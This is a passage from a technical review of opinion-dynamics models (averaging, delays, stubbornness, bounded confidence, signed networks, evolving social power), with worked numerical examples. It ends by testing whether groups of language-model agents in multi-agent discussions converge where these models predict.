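When the delay is at the limit, the gap between two agents swings back and forth in a steady cycle four times as long as the delay. When their opinions meet, both are still reacting to the moment of greatest disagreement, so they move past each other. Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out that networks with hubs tolerate less delay, because μ grows with the largest number of neighbours any agent has. Irregular delays also weaken the guarantee. For ten agents in a ring, *Average consensus problems in networks of agents with delayed communications* gives a bound on delay about sixty times smaller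 when delays differ between links and change over time than when they are equal and constant, though agents may tolerate longer delays than the bound guarantees.

The same effect appears when agents update in rounds. If two agents each move toward the other by half of the current gap between them, they agree in one round. If they instead move by half of the gap from one round earlier, a gap of 0.6 goes through 0.6, 0.6, 0, −0.6, −0.6, 0 and then repeats. The delay halves the largest value of e, the fraction of the gap each agent moves per round, at which the agents still converge, from just under 1 to just under 0.5.

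This result depends on delaying the agent's own opinion as well as its neighbour's, as the rule of Olfati-Saber and Murray does. The distinction matters for language models. *First and Second Order Consensus with Constant Uniform Delays* (2023) describes delaying both as the usual approach and contrasts it with giving the agent immediate access to its own state. With immediate access, two agents who move a fraction e towards each other's old opinions are still averaging opinions that one of them recently held. They therefore stay within the range of those opinions, and they converge for any e between 0 and 1.

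In most of the network experiments, agents see their own latest reply, so the 2004 bound is probably too strict for them. The bound fits better when an agent works out a correction from an old transcript and applies it to a position that has since changed.

### Agents who hold on to where they started

Agents can also stop moving while they still disagree. In the 1990s Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a rule in which everyone keeps some weight on their starting opinion in every round. Agent i's stubbornness, gᵢ, is that weight, and the rest goes to ordinary averaging:

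xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ) × (wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t))

Put the values of g on the diagonal of a matrix G, and let I be the identity matrix. Once opinions have stopped moving, x(t+1) equals x(t), and solving for it gives the limit:

x(∞) = [I − (I − G)W]⁻¹ G x(0)

(Many papers write the rule with 1 − g, an agent's susceptibility to influence, and call that λ.)

Two agents start with opinions of 0.2 and 0.8, and at each update, each gives half its weight to its starting opinion and half to the other's latest opinion. Their opinions settle at the values that satisfy x_A = 0.1 + 0.5x_B and x_B = 0.4 + 0.5x_A, which are 0.4 and 0.6, so a third of the original gap never closes.

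The two agents agree briefly on the way to that limit, with both at 0.5 after one round. In the second round, each agent's starting opinion pulls it back, so they move apart to 0.35 and 0.65. They then settle towards 0.4 and 0.6 in shrinking swings. An experiment with only one round of discussion would therefore record a consensus that disappears in the next round.

Stubbornness is different from self-weight. An agent with a high self-weight favors its latest opinion, which already reflects what others have told it, so self-weight only delays agreement. A stubborn agent keeps taking its original opinion into account. Yazici and colleagues' instructions to their "self-confident" agents concerned self-weight, whereas He and colleagues made stubbornness possible by leaving an agent's first message in its context.

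How much disagreement survives depends on the network as well. If all agents have the same stubbornness g, the fraction of a disagreement pattern that remains is

g / (1 − (1 − g)λ)

where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue in the weight matrix. With g at 0.1, a group in which everyone weights everyone equally keeps 10% of its disagreement. The two camps from the previous section, which give each other only 1% of their weight (λ = 0.98), keep 85% of the gap between them. A little stubbornness makes most of their division permanent, since each camp's starting opinion returns faster than influence from the other camp arrives.

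Proskurnikov and Tempo prove that opinions settle if every agent is at least slightly stubborn or is influenced, directly or through others, by an agent who is. This holds even in periodic networks. For example, if the two agents that copy each other each put a tenth of their weight on their starting opinions, their opinions oscillate less and less instead of swapping forever.

They also work through an example with four agents who start at −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1. The third gives all its weight to its own opinion, so it never moves. If the others only average, everyone ends at 0.6. If each agent's stubbornness equals its self-weight, which is between 0.2 and 0.3 for the other three, the final opinions are about 0.17, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.67. The other three have moved most of the way towards the third, but clear differences remain. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that experiments with small and medium-sized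 groups of people support the model, while many rival models lacked such support.

In all these cases the final opinions are weighted averages of the starting ones, so they stay inside the starting range. They can leave that range if the fixed opinion to which an agent returns isn't its starting opinion, which Proskurnikov and Tempo allow. Suppose the two agents again start at 0.2 and 0.8 but now put half their weight on 0.9 in every round. Both end at 0.9, so a rule with constant weights can produce consensus and drift together. The fixed opinion is a natural way to represent a model's own leaning, the position it tends towards whatever opinion an experimenter assigned to it.

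### Immovable agents and random meetings

An agent with a stubbornness of 1 never changes its opinion. Suppose one such agent stays at 0, another stays at 1, and a third gives equal weight to both of them and to itself. If the agents update simultaneously, the third settles at 0.5.

Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) show in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* that an agent influenced by two immovable agents, one with opinion 0 and the other with opinion 1, never settles if it hears from only one of them at a time. At each step, it meets one of the two at random and moves halfway towards that agent's opinion. Starting at 0.5, it might meet the agents with opinions 1, 0, 0 and 1 in turn, which would take it to 0.75, 0.375, 0.19 and 0.59. A long enough run of meetings with the same agent brings it arbitrarily close to that agent's opinion, and runs of any length keep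 occurring with both agents. In the long run, its opinion is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Its average over time is nevertheless predictable. If the agent moves a fraction e of the way at each meeting, a meeting multiplies the existing variance of its opinion by (1 − e)² and adds e²/4. The two effects balance when

variance = e / (4(2 − e))

This gives a standard deviation of 0.29 for e = 0.5 and 0.11 for e = 0.1, with an average of 0.5 in both cases. More cautious agents, which have a smaller e, wander less, but their opinions keep changing.

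In another of their examples, four agents stand in a line, with immovable agents at 0 and 1 at the ends and two ordinary agents between them. Each ordinary agent's long-run average must equal the mean of its neighbours' averages, which gives 1/3 and 2/3. When agents copy outright, any opinion can eventually be traced back, through the agents it was copied from, to one of the two ends. For the agent next to 0, the trail leads to 0 two thirds of the time and to 1 the remaining third, so its average is 1/3.

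Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the same behaviour occurs in any network of this kind. If two immovable agents with different opinions influence an ordinary agent, even indirectly, the ordinary agent's opinion fluctuates forever and never reaches lasting agreement with anyone else's. The average of that opinion over time settles at a value that doesn't depend on the ordinary agents' starting opinions. In large, well-mixed networks with few links to the immovable agents, most ordinary agents have nearly the same long-run average, but their opinions may be far apart at any given moment.

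Random meetings led the copying agents to consensus because once they all agreed, further meetings changed nothing. If two agents never change their opinions and disagree with each other, full agreement is impossible, and the other agents keep fluctuating. Partial stubbornness has a similar effect. When agents who follow the Friedkin-Johnsen rule meet at random, their opinions also keep fluctuating, though the time averages of those opinions settle.

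An experimenter may therefore learn little about the group from the last round of a single run. Two runs with the same agents and rules can end with quite different opinions, and only averages over many rounds or many runs are comparable.

### Agents who move away from one another

In the models so far, every agent moves towards the opinions of the agents it reads. Some models also include negative influence, and *Dynamics over Signed Networks* (Shi, Altafini and Baras, 2017) distinguishes two forms. Under the opposing rule, an agent moves towards the opposite of its neighbour's opinion. Under the repelling rule, it moves away from its neighbour's opinion.

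The opposing rule needs a scale with a neutral point, so opinions here run from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral. Weights can now be negative, and the absolute values in each row sum to one. If two agents start at 0.8 and 0.2, and each gives a weight of 0.5 to itself and −0.5 to the other, the first moves to 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and the second to 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. Both then stay there, on opposite sides of neutral, although they started on the same side.

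Claudio Altafini found in 2013 that agents in a strongly connected network settle at two opposite values, c and −c, only if the network is structurally balanced. This means the agents can be divided into two camps, with only positive weights inside each camp and only negative weights between them. Without structural balance, all opinions go to zero.

This happens because reversing the sign of every opinion in one camp makes the negative weights between the camps positive. The agents are then doing ordinary averaging, which leads to a consensus on c. Restoring the original signs puts that one camp at −c. When agents update in rounds, this result still requires the usual conditions for consensus. For example, two agents who each adopt the exact opposite of the other's opinion, with no weight on their own, would go from 0.8 and 0.2 to −0.2 and −0.8 and back again forever.

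Three agents start with opinions of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The first two are allies and both oppose the third, so the network is balanced. Each agent gives a weight of 1/2 to itself, 1/4 to an ally and −1/4 to an opponent. The allies end at the average of the starting opinions with the third agent's sign reversed, (0.9 + 0.1 − 0.2)/3 ≈ 0.27, and their opponent ends at −0.27.

If the first two agents also oppose each other, the three can't be divided into two camps, because any two agents in the same camp would be opponents. After the first round, all three opinions shrink towards zero by a quarter per round. Opposition between all the agents thus produces a consensus on neutrality, because each agent is drawn towards the opposites of the other two opinions, and these pull it in conflicting directions.

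The repelling rule leads to very different results. Under this rule, repulsion depends on the difference between two opinions, so the neutral point has no role (*Spreading and Structural Balance on Signed Networks*, 2022). For two agents, the rule is equivalent to using a negative e in the over-reaction formula. If each agent moves away from the other by a tenth of the gap, the gap grows by 20% per round, and agents who start at 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 reach its ends in nine rounds.

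Which rule is plausible depends on the question. A committed opponent of a political party might well take the opposite side of whatever the party supports. But an agent that distrusts a forecaster's estimate of 30% has no good reason to believe 70%. Starting two hostile agents at the same non-neutral opinion distinguishes the rules. Under the repelling rule, they stay where they are because there is no difference to widen. Under the opposing rule with weights of 0.5 and −0.5, both jump to neutral.

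## What happens when influence weights change over time?

The rules so far keep every influence weight fixed. In many groups the weights change because agents come and go, a platform shows each agent different posts every day, or agents learn whom to trust. The update is then x(t+1) = W(t) x(t), where the weight matrix W(t) can differ from round to round, so the eigenvalues of any single matrix no longer determine the outcome.

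Suppose A, B and C start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In odd rounds, A and B both adopt the average of their two opinions, while C keeps its own. In even rounds, B and C average theirs, and A keeps its own. No single round connects all three agents, and repeating only one kind of round would always leave one of them out, but alternating the two brings all three toward 0.5. The opinions move to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.8, then to 0.35, 0.575 and 0.575, and from then on the gap between A and C halves every round.

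### Links that come and go

Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, proved a general version of this result. They wanted to explain a physics simulation in which particles keep turning towards the average direction of their neighbours and eventually all move the same way, although the neighbours keep changing. They showed that the agents reach consensus if time can be divided into consecutive stretches of bounded length such that the links occurring during each stretch, pooled into one network, connect the whole group. In their model, links are mutual and each agent gives equal weight to itself and its current neighbours, so in a group of n agents every nonzero weight is at least 1/n.

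Moreau's *Time-dependent unidirectional communication in multi-agent systems* extended the theorem to one-way links and unequal weights. When the links from any time window of some fixed length are combined, at least one agent must influence all the others, directly or indirectly. This agent can differ between windows. Every weight in use, including the weight each agent gives itself, must also stay above a fixed positive minimum.

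Moreau's proof tracks the agents at the two ends of the opinion range. An agent that has moved off the highest opinion can't return to it, because its own lower opinion always counts in its average. The agent whose influence reaches everyone can't be at both ends, so in each stretch at least one agent at one end or the other is influenced by a different opinion and moves away from that end. After n − 1 stretches at least one end is empty, so the range has narrowed.

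The proof requires every agent to keep some self-weight in every round, whereas with constant weights one such agent was enough. Suppose that in odd rounds A copies B and B copies C, while C keeps its opinion. In even rounds B copies A and C copies B, while A keeps its opinion. Either rule, repeated every round, would produce consensus within two rounds. But if the rules alternate and A, B and C start with opinions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their opinions become 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and alternate between those two states forever.

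The bound on the length of the stretches matters too, at least when links are one-way. In Moreau's counterexample, B carries opinions between A and C, who never read each other. Whenever an agent reads another, it moves halfway towards it. A starts at 0, and B and C start at 1. First, A and B read each other once. Then B reads C once without C reading B, and then they read each other. Next, B reads A twice before they read each other. The phases keep alternating between C and A, each one round longer than the last. By the time A reads B again, B has almost adopted A's opinion, so A barely moves towards C. The gap between A and C shrinks to 0.5, 0.375 and 0.328, but it never falls below about 0.29.

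If B skipped the one-way readings, A and C would agree, so the extra communication prevents consensus here. Moreau shows that this can't happen when all links are mutual. The group then reaches consensus even if the waits grow without limit, as long as the links that keep recurring connect the group. *Consensus of Multiagent Systems under Communication Failure* (Bentaibi, Caravenna and colleagues, 2024) proves a broader sufficient condition that includes Moreau's as a special case.

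When influence weights change over time, each agent generally no longer has a fixed share of influence. The consensus depends on the whole sequence of networks as well as on the starting opinions, so it is possible to know that a group will agree without knowing what it will agree on.

### Weights that fade

The floor on the weights matters even if two agents read each other in every round. Let each of them give the other a weight of 1/4 in the first round, 1/16 in the second, 1/64 in the third, and so on. As before, a weight of w on both sides multiplies the gap by 1 − 2w, so the fraction that remains forever is

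(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/8) × (1 − 1/32) × (1 − 1/128) × … ≈ 0.42

In one example, two agents start with opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 and end up at about 0.37 and 0.63. They never stop influencing each other, but the weights add up to only 1/3 over all time, which is too little to close the gap. As long as the weights stay below 1/2, the gap closes completely if and only if their sum is infinite.

The floor is therefore sufficient for agreement but not necessary. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, show this with an example they call the hardening of positions. One agent never changes its opinion, and from round 2 onwards the other gives it a weight of 1/t in round t. These weights eventually fall below any floor, yet the agents still approach agreement. The fraction of the gap left after round t is 1/t, so it takes 100 rounds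 to get down to 1%. If the second agent hardens faster, with a weight of 1/t², the gap never shrinks below half its original size.

A self-weight that rises towards one quickly enough permanently prevents agreement. This disagreement can look just like the effect of stubbornness, although these agents put no weight on their starting opinions after the first round.

### Agents who ignore distant opinions

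In these examples the weights follow a schedule that has nothing to do with what the agents think. Hegselmann and Krause's main model makes the weights depend on the opinions themselves. Each agent has a confidence bound, ε, and takes seriously only opinions within that distance of its own:

xᵢ(t+1) = the average of all xⱼ(t) for which |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ ε

The average includes the agent's own opinion. Here are five agents with a confidence bound of 0.25.

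| Round | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the first round, A and C each hear only B, and B hears both. D and E hear only each other. By the second round, A and C are close enough to hear each other too, and the group ends up split into two camps, at 0.2 and 0.9. If the bound were 0.45, C and D could hear each other from the start, and all five agents would agree on about 0.46 after four rounds.

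Every weight in use is at least 1/5 here, so the floor holds, but the connection between the camps fails. Once two neighbouring opinions are more than ε apart, the split is permanent, because agents on each side hear only opinions from their own side and cannot move into the gap. *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) restates the standard theorem that the process stops completely after finitely many rounds, with any two camps more than ε apart. *A quadratic lower bound for the convergence rate* (2014) proves that the worst-case number of rounds grows at least as fast as the square of the number of agents, so large groups can take a long time to stop.

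A group can split even when there is no gap in the starting opinions. Six agents at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with a bound of exactly 0.2, form a chain in which each agent can hear its neighbours. The agents at the ends have neighbours on only one side, so they move inwards first. Each forms a cluster with the next agent along, and the cluster then outweighs the one neighbour that the nearby middle agent has on its other side. In the fifth round the two middle agents move to 0.38 and 0.62, too far apart to influence each other, and the group ends in camps at about 0.33 and 0.67.

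Hegselmann and Krause saw the same process in simulations of 625 agents with random starting opinions. In single runs from the same start, a bound of 0.01 left 38 different opinions, 0.15 left two camps, and 0.25 produced consensus. The five agents in the table, however, split at 0.25. Among 625 random opinions there is almost certainly no gap that wide, so small and large groups can have different results even when every agent follows the same rule.

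They also tried agents that are more open to opinions on one side of their own than on the other. An agent at 0.4 might then be influenced by an agent at 0.6 that ignores it. The group's average opinion moved towards the favoured side, and moved furthest when agents were hardly open to the other side at all. So if members discount opinions below their own more than opinions above, a group can drift a long way without any member having a preferred position on the topic.

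The analysis is harder when each agent has its own bound. Suppose two agents with narrow bounds hold opinions at 0 and 1, and a third starts at 0.6 with a bound wide enough to include both. The outer two never move, and the third agent's distance from 0.5 shrinks to a third in each round without ever reaching zero. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Hegselmann-Krause Model for Opinion Dynamics in Finite Dimensions* (2014) uses a similar example to show that such groups may never reach a steady state. Whether opinions always converge under unequal bounds was still an open problem in 2016, when *Partial Convergence of Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics* (2016) solved it for some special cases.

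### When agents meet in pairs

Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000), in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, applied a similar idea to random meetings. At each step two agents meet, and if their opinions x and x′ differ by less than a threshold d, both move a fraction μ of the way:

x becomes x + μ(x′ − x), and x′ becomes x′ + μ(x − x′)

The fraction μ is at most 0.5, and at that value the two agents meet in the middle. In simulations with opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the number of large camps was roughly 1/(2d), where d is the threshold. Each camp attracts everyone within about d on either side, so it covers a stretch of about 2d. A threshold of 0.5 gives one camp, and a threshold of 0.1 gives about five. Population size and μ mainly affected how long the process took.

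That last finding is about large populations. Three agents at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with a threshold of 0.25 and μ at 0.5, always split. If the first two happen to meet first, both move to 0.4 and can no longer interact with the third, and the first agent is cut off in the same way if the last two meet first. With μ at 0.1, the middle agent moves slowly enough that it can keep talking to both sides and bring them together. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule with the same threshold, the three agents agree on 0.5 in two rounds, because the middle agent hears both neighbours at once. A researcher who switches from simultaneous posts to private conversations may therefore turn consensus into division without changing how open-minded the agents are.

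Deffuant and colleagues also gave each agent yes-or-no positions on several topics and let two agents influence each other only if they disagreed on few enough topics. Camps formed again, but the positions of different camps were uncorrelated rather than opposite. So DeMarzo and colleagues' prediction that opinions on many issues line up on a single scale depends on agents continuing to listen to everyone in their network.

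### Self-confidence that follows influence

Weights can also depend on how earlier discussions turned out. Jia, Mirtabatabaei and colleagues study a group that discusses one issue after another in *Opinion Dynamics and the Evolution of Social Power in Influence Networks* (2015). During each discussion, the weights stay constant and the agents repeatedly average their opinions until they agree. Each agent's self-weight for the next issue is then set to its share of influence over the previous issue's outcome. Their DeGroot-Friedkin model draws on the sociological hypothesis of reflected appraisal, which holds that people's confidence in themselves follows how others treat them. Friedkin had earlier found empirically that people's reported self-weights rose or fell with their control over previous outcomes.

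An agent divides whatever weight it doesn't keep among the others in proportions that never change. Let cᵢ be the influence share agent i would have if all self-weights were equal, and let aᵢ be its actual self-weight. Solving sW = s for the influence shares gives

sᵢ = K × cᵢ / (1 − aᵢ)

where K is whatever number makes the shares sum to one. An agent that keeps more weight on its own opinion gains influence, because the others go on listening to it while it listens less to them. That influence becomes its self-weight on the next issue, which raises its influence again.

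This feedback doesn't always give one agent all the influence. Suppose B and C each give A two thirds of the weight they don't keep and give each other the remaining third, while A splits the weight it doesn't keep equally between them. With equal self-weights, A's influence share is 40% and the others have 30% each. Over many issues under this rule, A's share rises to 50% and the others fall to 25% each. If all agents would have the same share under equal self-weights, they also end with equal shares under this rule, whatever self-weights they start with.

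The extreme case is a star, where B and C listen only to A. If all three start with equal self-weights, A's influence share on issue m is (m + 1)/(m + 3). That is 50% on the first issue, 85% on the tenth and 98% on the hundredth, and in the limit A decides everything. Jia and colleagues prove that the agents' final ranking by influence always matches their ranking by cᵢ, and that influence tends to concentrate among the highest-ranked agents.

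The rule doesn't depend on whether A was right. As A's share approaches 100%, the group's consensus becomes no more accurate than A's starting opinion. Golub and Jackson warned of this failure in crowds with a dominant member.

The model assumes that each discussion has effectively finished before anyone's self-weight changes. If self-weights change during the discussion, researchers need a different version of the model, according to *Evolution of Social Power in Social Networks with Dynamic Topology* (2017). *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks* (2025) extends self-appraisal to stubborn agents.

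### Trust earned by accuracy

One remedy is to give more weight to agents who have been right. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (Eger, 2013) models a group that discusses a sequence of topics and learns the truth after each one. Each agent then adds a fixed amount to the weight it gives anyone whose opinion was within a set distance of the truth, and rescales its weights to sum to one. In some versions, the increase is smaller when many agents were right, since the question was probably easy.

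This leads large groups to agree on the correct answer if every agent's starting errors average out to zero. Eger doubts that this condition often holds. When more than a hundred people answered sixteen general-knowledge questions, the median answer was within 10% of the truth on only eight of them.

When some agents are biased, the consensus is generally a mixture of biased and unbiased opinions. The rule can even make the consensus less accurate than equal weights would. Suppose half of a large crowd always starts 0.05 too high, while the other half makes independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. If an opinion counts as correct within 0.1 of the truth, the biased half is correct every time and the unbiased half only 38% of the time. If agents trust each other roughly in proportion to those rates, the biased half gets 72% of the weight, and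 the consensus ends up about 0.036 too high. The error would have been 0.025 with equal weights and close to zero with no weight on the biased half.

Someone who can ask only one agent is better off asking a biased one here. In a large group, however, random errors cancel out while the shared bias remains. Eger shows that the rule is close to optimal for an agent who assumes that everyone's errors average out to zero. Such an agent has no reason to look for a shared bias.

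The weights also depend on which opinions the agents check against the truth. If they check final opinions after reaching consensus, everyone holds the same opinion and earns the same bonus. This pushes the weights towards equality, and past performance stops distinguishing good judges from bad ones. Checking starting opinions avoids this. To do so, AI agents that track one another's accuracy would have to record each agent's answer before the discussion.

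Eger proves that if some agents take the opposite position to agents they dislike, members of the group can end up arbitrarily far from the truth, even when everyone starts with nearly perfect information. In simulations, the group was also less accurate when agents gave extra trust to those who agreed with them.

### The limit on all these rules

In every rule in this section except Eger's opposition model, the weights are non-negative and sum to one in each round, so no agent's opinion can leave the range of the initial opinions. The earlier argument for constant weights still applies because it considers only one round at a time, so it holds whether the weights depend on a schedule, the opinions or past results. Eger's model is an exception because agents can use the reverse of another agent's opinion, so their updates are not always averages.

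If every agent's next opinion lies between the current lowest and highest opinions, some set of weights would produce those next opinions exactly. A researcher who lets the weights vary freely can therefore fit any such history after the fact, including one in which opinions slide to one end of the range. When opinions stay inside the range, the researcher can test the averaging model only by specifying in advance how the weights will change.

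## Do language-model agents end where averaging predicts?

Yazici and colleagues specified the weights in advance by writing them into the agents' instructions. Given those weights, averaging predicts how fast disagreement should shrink and which opinion the group should settle on. Disagreement shrank at the predicted rate, but the agents did not settle on the predicted opinion.

### The right speed and the wrong destination

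To test the speed of convergence, the researchers ran 110 experiments, varying the density of the network and giving the "self-confident" agents self-weights of 65% to 90%. On average, the standard deviation of the scores halved in close to the number of rounds that the second eigenvalue predicts. In 50 discussions of Bitcoin, the standard deviation fell exponentially from about 0.4 to about 0.1. Averaging would have taken it to zero, but 0.1 is less than one step on the rating model's seven-step scale, so rating errors could explain the remaining spread.

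Some of the agreement came from the instructions. When the researchers stopped telling agents how much weight to keep on their own opinions, the final standard deviation of opinions was 0.165 instead of 0.083.

One study compared each group's final opinion with the consensus that averaging predicts from the starting opinions, on eight topics including euthanasia, gene editing and remote work. When the final opinions were sorted into "for", "neutral" and "against", the prediction was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. With only "for" and "against", it was right 60% of the time. The typical error was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

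The 32% accuracy mainly shows that most groups didn't end up neutral, because averaging predicts a roughly neutral ending almost every time. Each agent started for, neutral or against with equal probability, so the average of twenty starting opinions is rarely far from the middle. With equal influence shares, it lies between 0.3 and 0.7 in about 97% of groups.

A further 150 experiments are more convincing because they started with a large majority on one side. Groups that began mostly against Bitcoin stayed against it, while groups that began mostly in favour could still end up against it. On veganism, the agents moved the other way, towards approval. A weighted average could produce this pattern only if a few dissenters held most of the influence and were always on the same side of the topic.

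### A rule with a leaning

The simplest repair is to add the model's own leaning to the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, as a fixed position towards which every agent moves in each round. With b for the leaning, h for the weight on it and g for stubbornness, the rule becomes

xᵢ(t+1) = g xᵢ(0) + h b + (1 − g − h) × (wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t))

Probine and colleagues fit this rule to their data, with the same g, h and b for every agent in a group.

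Suppose first that stubbornness is zero. Subtracting b from both sides shows that an agent's next distance from the leaning is 1 − h times a weighted average of the agents' current distances. Each step therefore multiplies the largest distance by at most 1 − h. With h = 0.3, at most 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of it remains after five steps. If the leaning is 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, an agent that starts at −1 is 1.6 away from it and, after five steps, at most 0.27 away, regardless of the network or the other agents' opinions.

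Under this rule, consensus is not evidence that agents influenced one another, because each agent approaches b on its own and they would reach consensus even if they never read each other.

Adding a little stubbornness changes the destination only slightly. If s · x(0) is the consensus that plain averaging would reach, the group's weighted average now settles at

(g × s · x(0) + h × b) / (g + h)

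With g = 0.04 and h = 0.3, the starting opinions contribute 12% of the final position and the leaning contributes 88%.

The rule can also explain how Yazici and colleagues' agents could converge at the speed averaging predicts but end at a different opinion. With no stubbornness, the slowest disagreement is multiplied by (1 − h)λ₂ each round, and the group's distance from the leaning by 1 − h. If λ₂ is 0.9 and the leaning weight h is 0.03, disagreement halves in 5.1 rounds, compared with 6.6 without a leaning. That difference would be hard to see in noisy averages, but after eighty rounds only 9% of the group's original distance from the leaning would be left. A leaning weight of 0.3 would have cut the halving time to 1.5 rounds, which the researchers could hardly have missed. So the leaning was probably weak in any one round, and determined where the agents ended because the conversations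 were long.

### How much the leaning explains

Probine and colleagues tested the rule on conversations about climate change, vaccines and gun control. They ran groups of thirty agents on small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with four to eight billion parameters. For each combination of model and topic, they fitted eight rules to 24 conversations and used each rule to predict another eight conversations from their starting opinions. The rules combined averaging, stubbornness, a leaning and extra weight on like-minded peers in different ways.

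Adding the leaning reduced the error in the group's mean opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama and by 56% to 66% for Qwen. For Gemma, it reduced the error by 85% on vaccines but only 24% on gun control and 14% on climate change. Adding stubbornness hardly improved the predictions, and giving extra weight to like-minded peers made no measurable difference once the rule included a leaning. In a repeat with sixty Llama agents discussing vaccines, the reduction was again 88%.

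The table shows the fitted values for the fullest version of the rule, as ranges over the three topics. The four weights sum to one within each topic.

| Model | Weight on own last opinion | Weight on neighbours | Weight on leaning | Weight on starting opinion | Position of leaning (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.60–0.66 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.17–0.37 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.35–0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.65–0.67 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.26–0.31 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.60–0.85 |
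| Qwen 3 | 0.61–0.70 | 0.05–0.17 | 0.20–0.27 | 0.00 | 0.49–0.64 |

The weight on an agent's own last opinion mostly reflects how short the researchers made each time step. Long-run opinions depend on the balance between the weight on neighbours and the weight on the agent's leaning. Only Gemma agents on gun control gave the two nearly equal weight, and Llama agents gave their neighbours almost none.

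Probine and colleagues also tried a rule in which agents have a leaning and a starting opinion but no neighbours. It predicted the mean about as well as the full rule and was sometimes the best of the eight. This is only weak evidence that the agents barely influenced one another, because when influence shares are nearly equal, averaging leaves the mean where it is, however strongly the agents affect each other. Influence should affect how far apart the agents remain, and for most combinations, including the leaning made the predicted variance slightly worse.

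### Confidence that leaves the opinion range

A leaning that pulls agents outside their starting range is easiest to recognise when they all start with nearly the same opinion. In one of Pokharel and Dantu's conversations, three agents running on Llama 3.1 70B discussed a patient whose correct diagnosis was COVID. They started with almost identical probabilities, but over five rounds the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93, which no weighted average of their starting opinions could have produced.

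Pokharel and Dantu explain the rise with a hidden anchor, a position of the agent's own that never appears in the messages. In their ring, where agent i reads only agent j, the rule is

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + a × (xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)) + hᵢ × (bᵢ − xᵢ(t))

The first correction moves the agent towards its neighbour and the second towards its anchor, bᵢ. The anchor can differ between agents, unlike the leaning in Probine and colleagues' rule. Setting hᵢ to zero gives DeGroot's rule, and placing the anchor at the agent's starting opinion gives a form of the Friedkin-Johnsen rule.

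Suppose all three agents start at 0.60 and each gives a weight of 0.34 to an anchor at 0.95. That weight is about the average that Pokharel and Dantu estimate for Llama. The neighbours have no effect, since everyone agrees. Each agent moves to 0.72, 0.80 and 0.85 in the first three rounds and reaches 0.91 after five.

The researchers can't observe an agent's anchor, so they infer it from how opinions change. The formula expresses each change as a sum of three terms, and the researchers use least squares to estimate the unknowns a, hᵢ and the product hᵢbᵢ. Dividing the product by hᵢ gives the anchor, bᵢ. When hᵢ is close to zero, a small error in either estimate can cause a very large error in the anchor. Each conversation also provides only five changes per agent for estimating both numbers.

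The anchor rule has so many free quantities that it is bound to match the conversations it was fitted to, so predicting a new conversation is a fairer test. Pokharel and Dantu had three conversations about each of ten patients, so they fitted each rule to two and predicted the changes in the third. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as accurate as always guessing the average change, and negative for worse ones.

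| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen | Hidden anchor | Patients for whom the anchor rule was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 2 of 10 |

For Llama, the anchor also improves predictions on new conversations. For gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, it makes them noticeably worse, although the anchor rule had reached an R² of 0.61 on the conversations used for fitting. For Qwen, the anchor rule is more often the better predictor, but its average accuracy is no higher. Pokharel and Dantu conclude that gpt-oss agents essentially average. That conclusion seems too strong, because averaging predicts only 13% of the variation in how these agents' opinions change.

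The estimated pull towards the anchor was about equally strong in all three models, but Llama's anchors lay farther outside the starting range. For the correct diagnosis, they were typically 0.33 beyond it, compared with 0.10 for the other models. In 77% of Llama's conversations, at least one agent's probability for the correct diagnosis rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value, compared with 23% for Qwen and 27% for gpt-oss. With a threshold of 0.02, the figure is about 75% for all three models, because when agents start close together, even random variation between answers takes them out of the range.

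The anchor may not be the model's knowledge, even though confidence in the right answer rose. Llama groups put the correct disease first in only 43% of conversations, compared with 57% for the other two models, so an anchor can evidently favor a wrong answer. The experiment also had no run with a single agent, so Llama agents may just become more confident each time they reread their own answer.

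### A view on the topic, or a habit of agreeing

A model may lean towards "yes" because it favours that position on the topic or because it tends to agree with any statement it is given. Testing only one wording of a statement can't distinguish between these causes. For example, all nine leanings that Probine and colleagues estimated were on the positive side of the scale, which fits either explanation.

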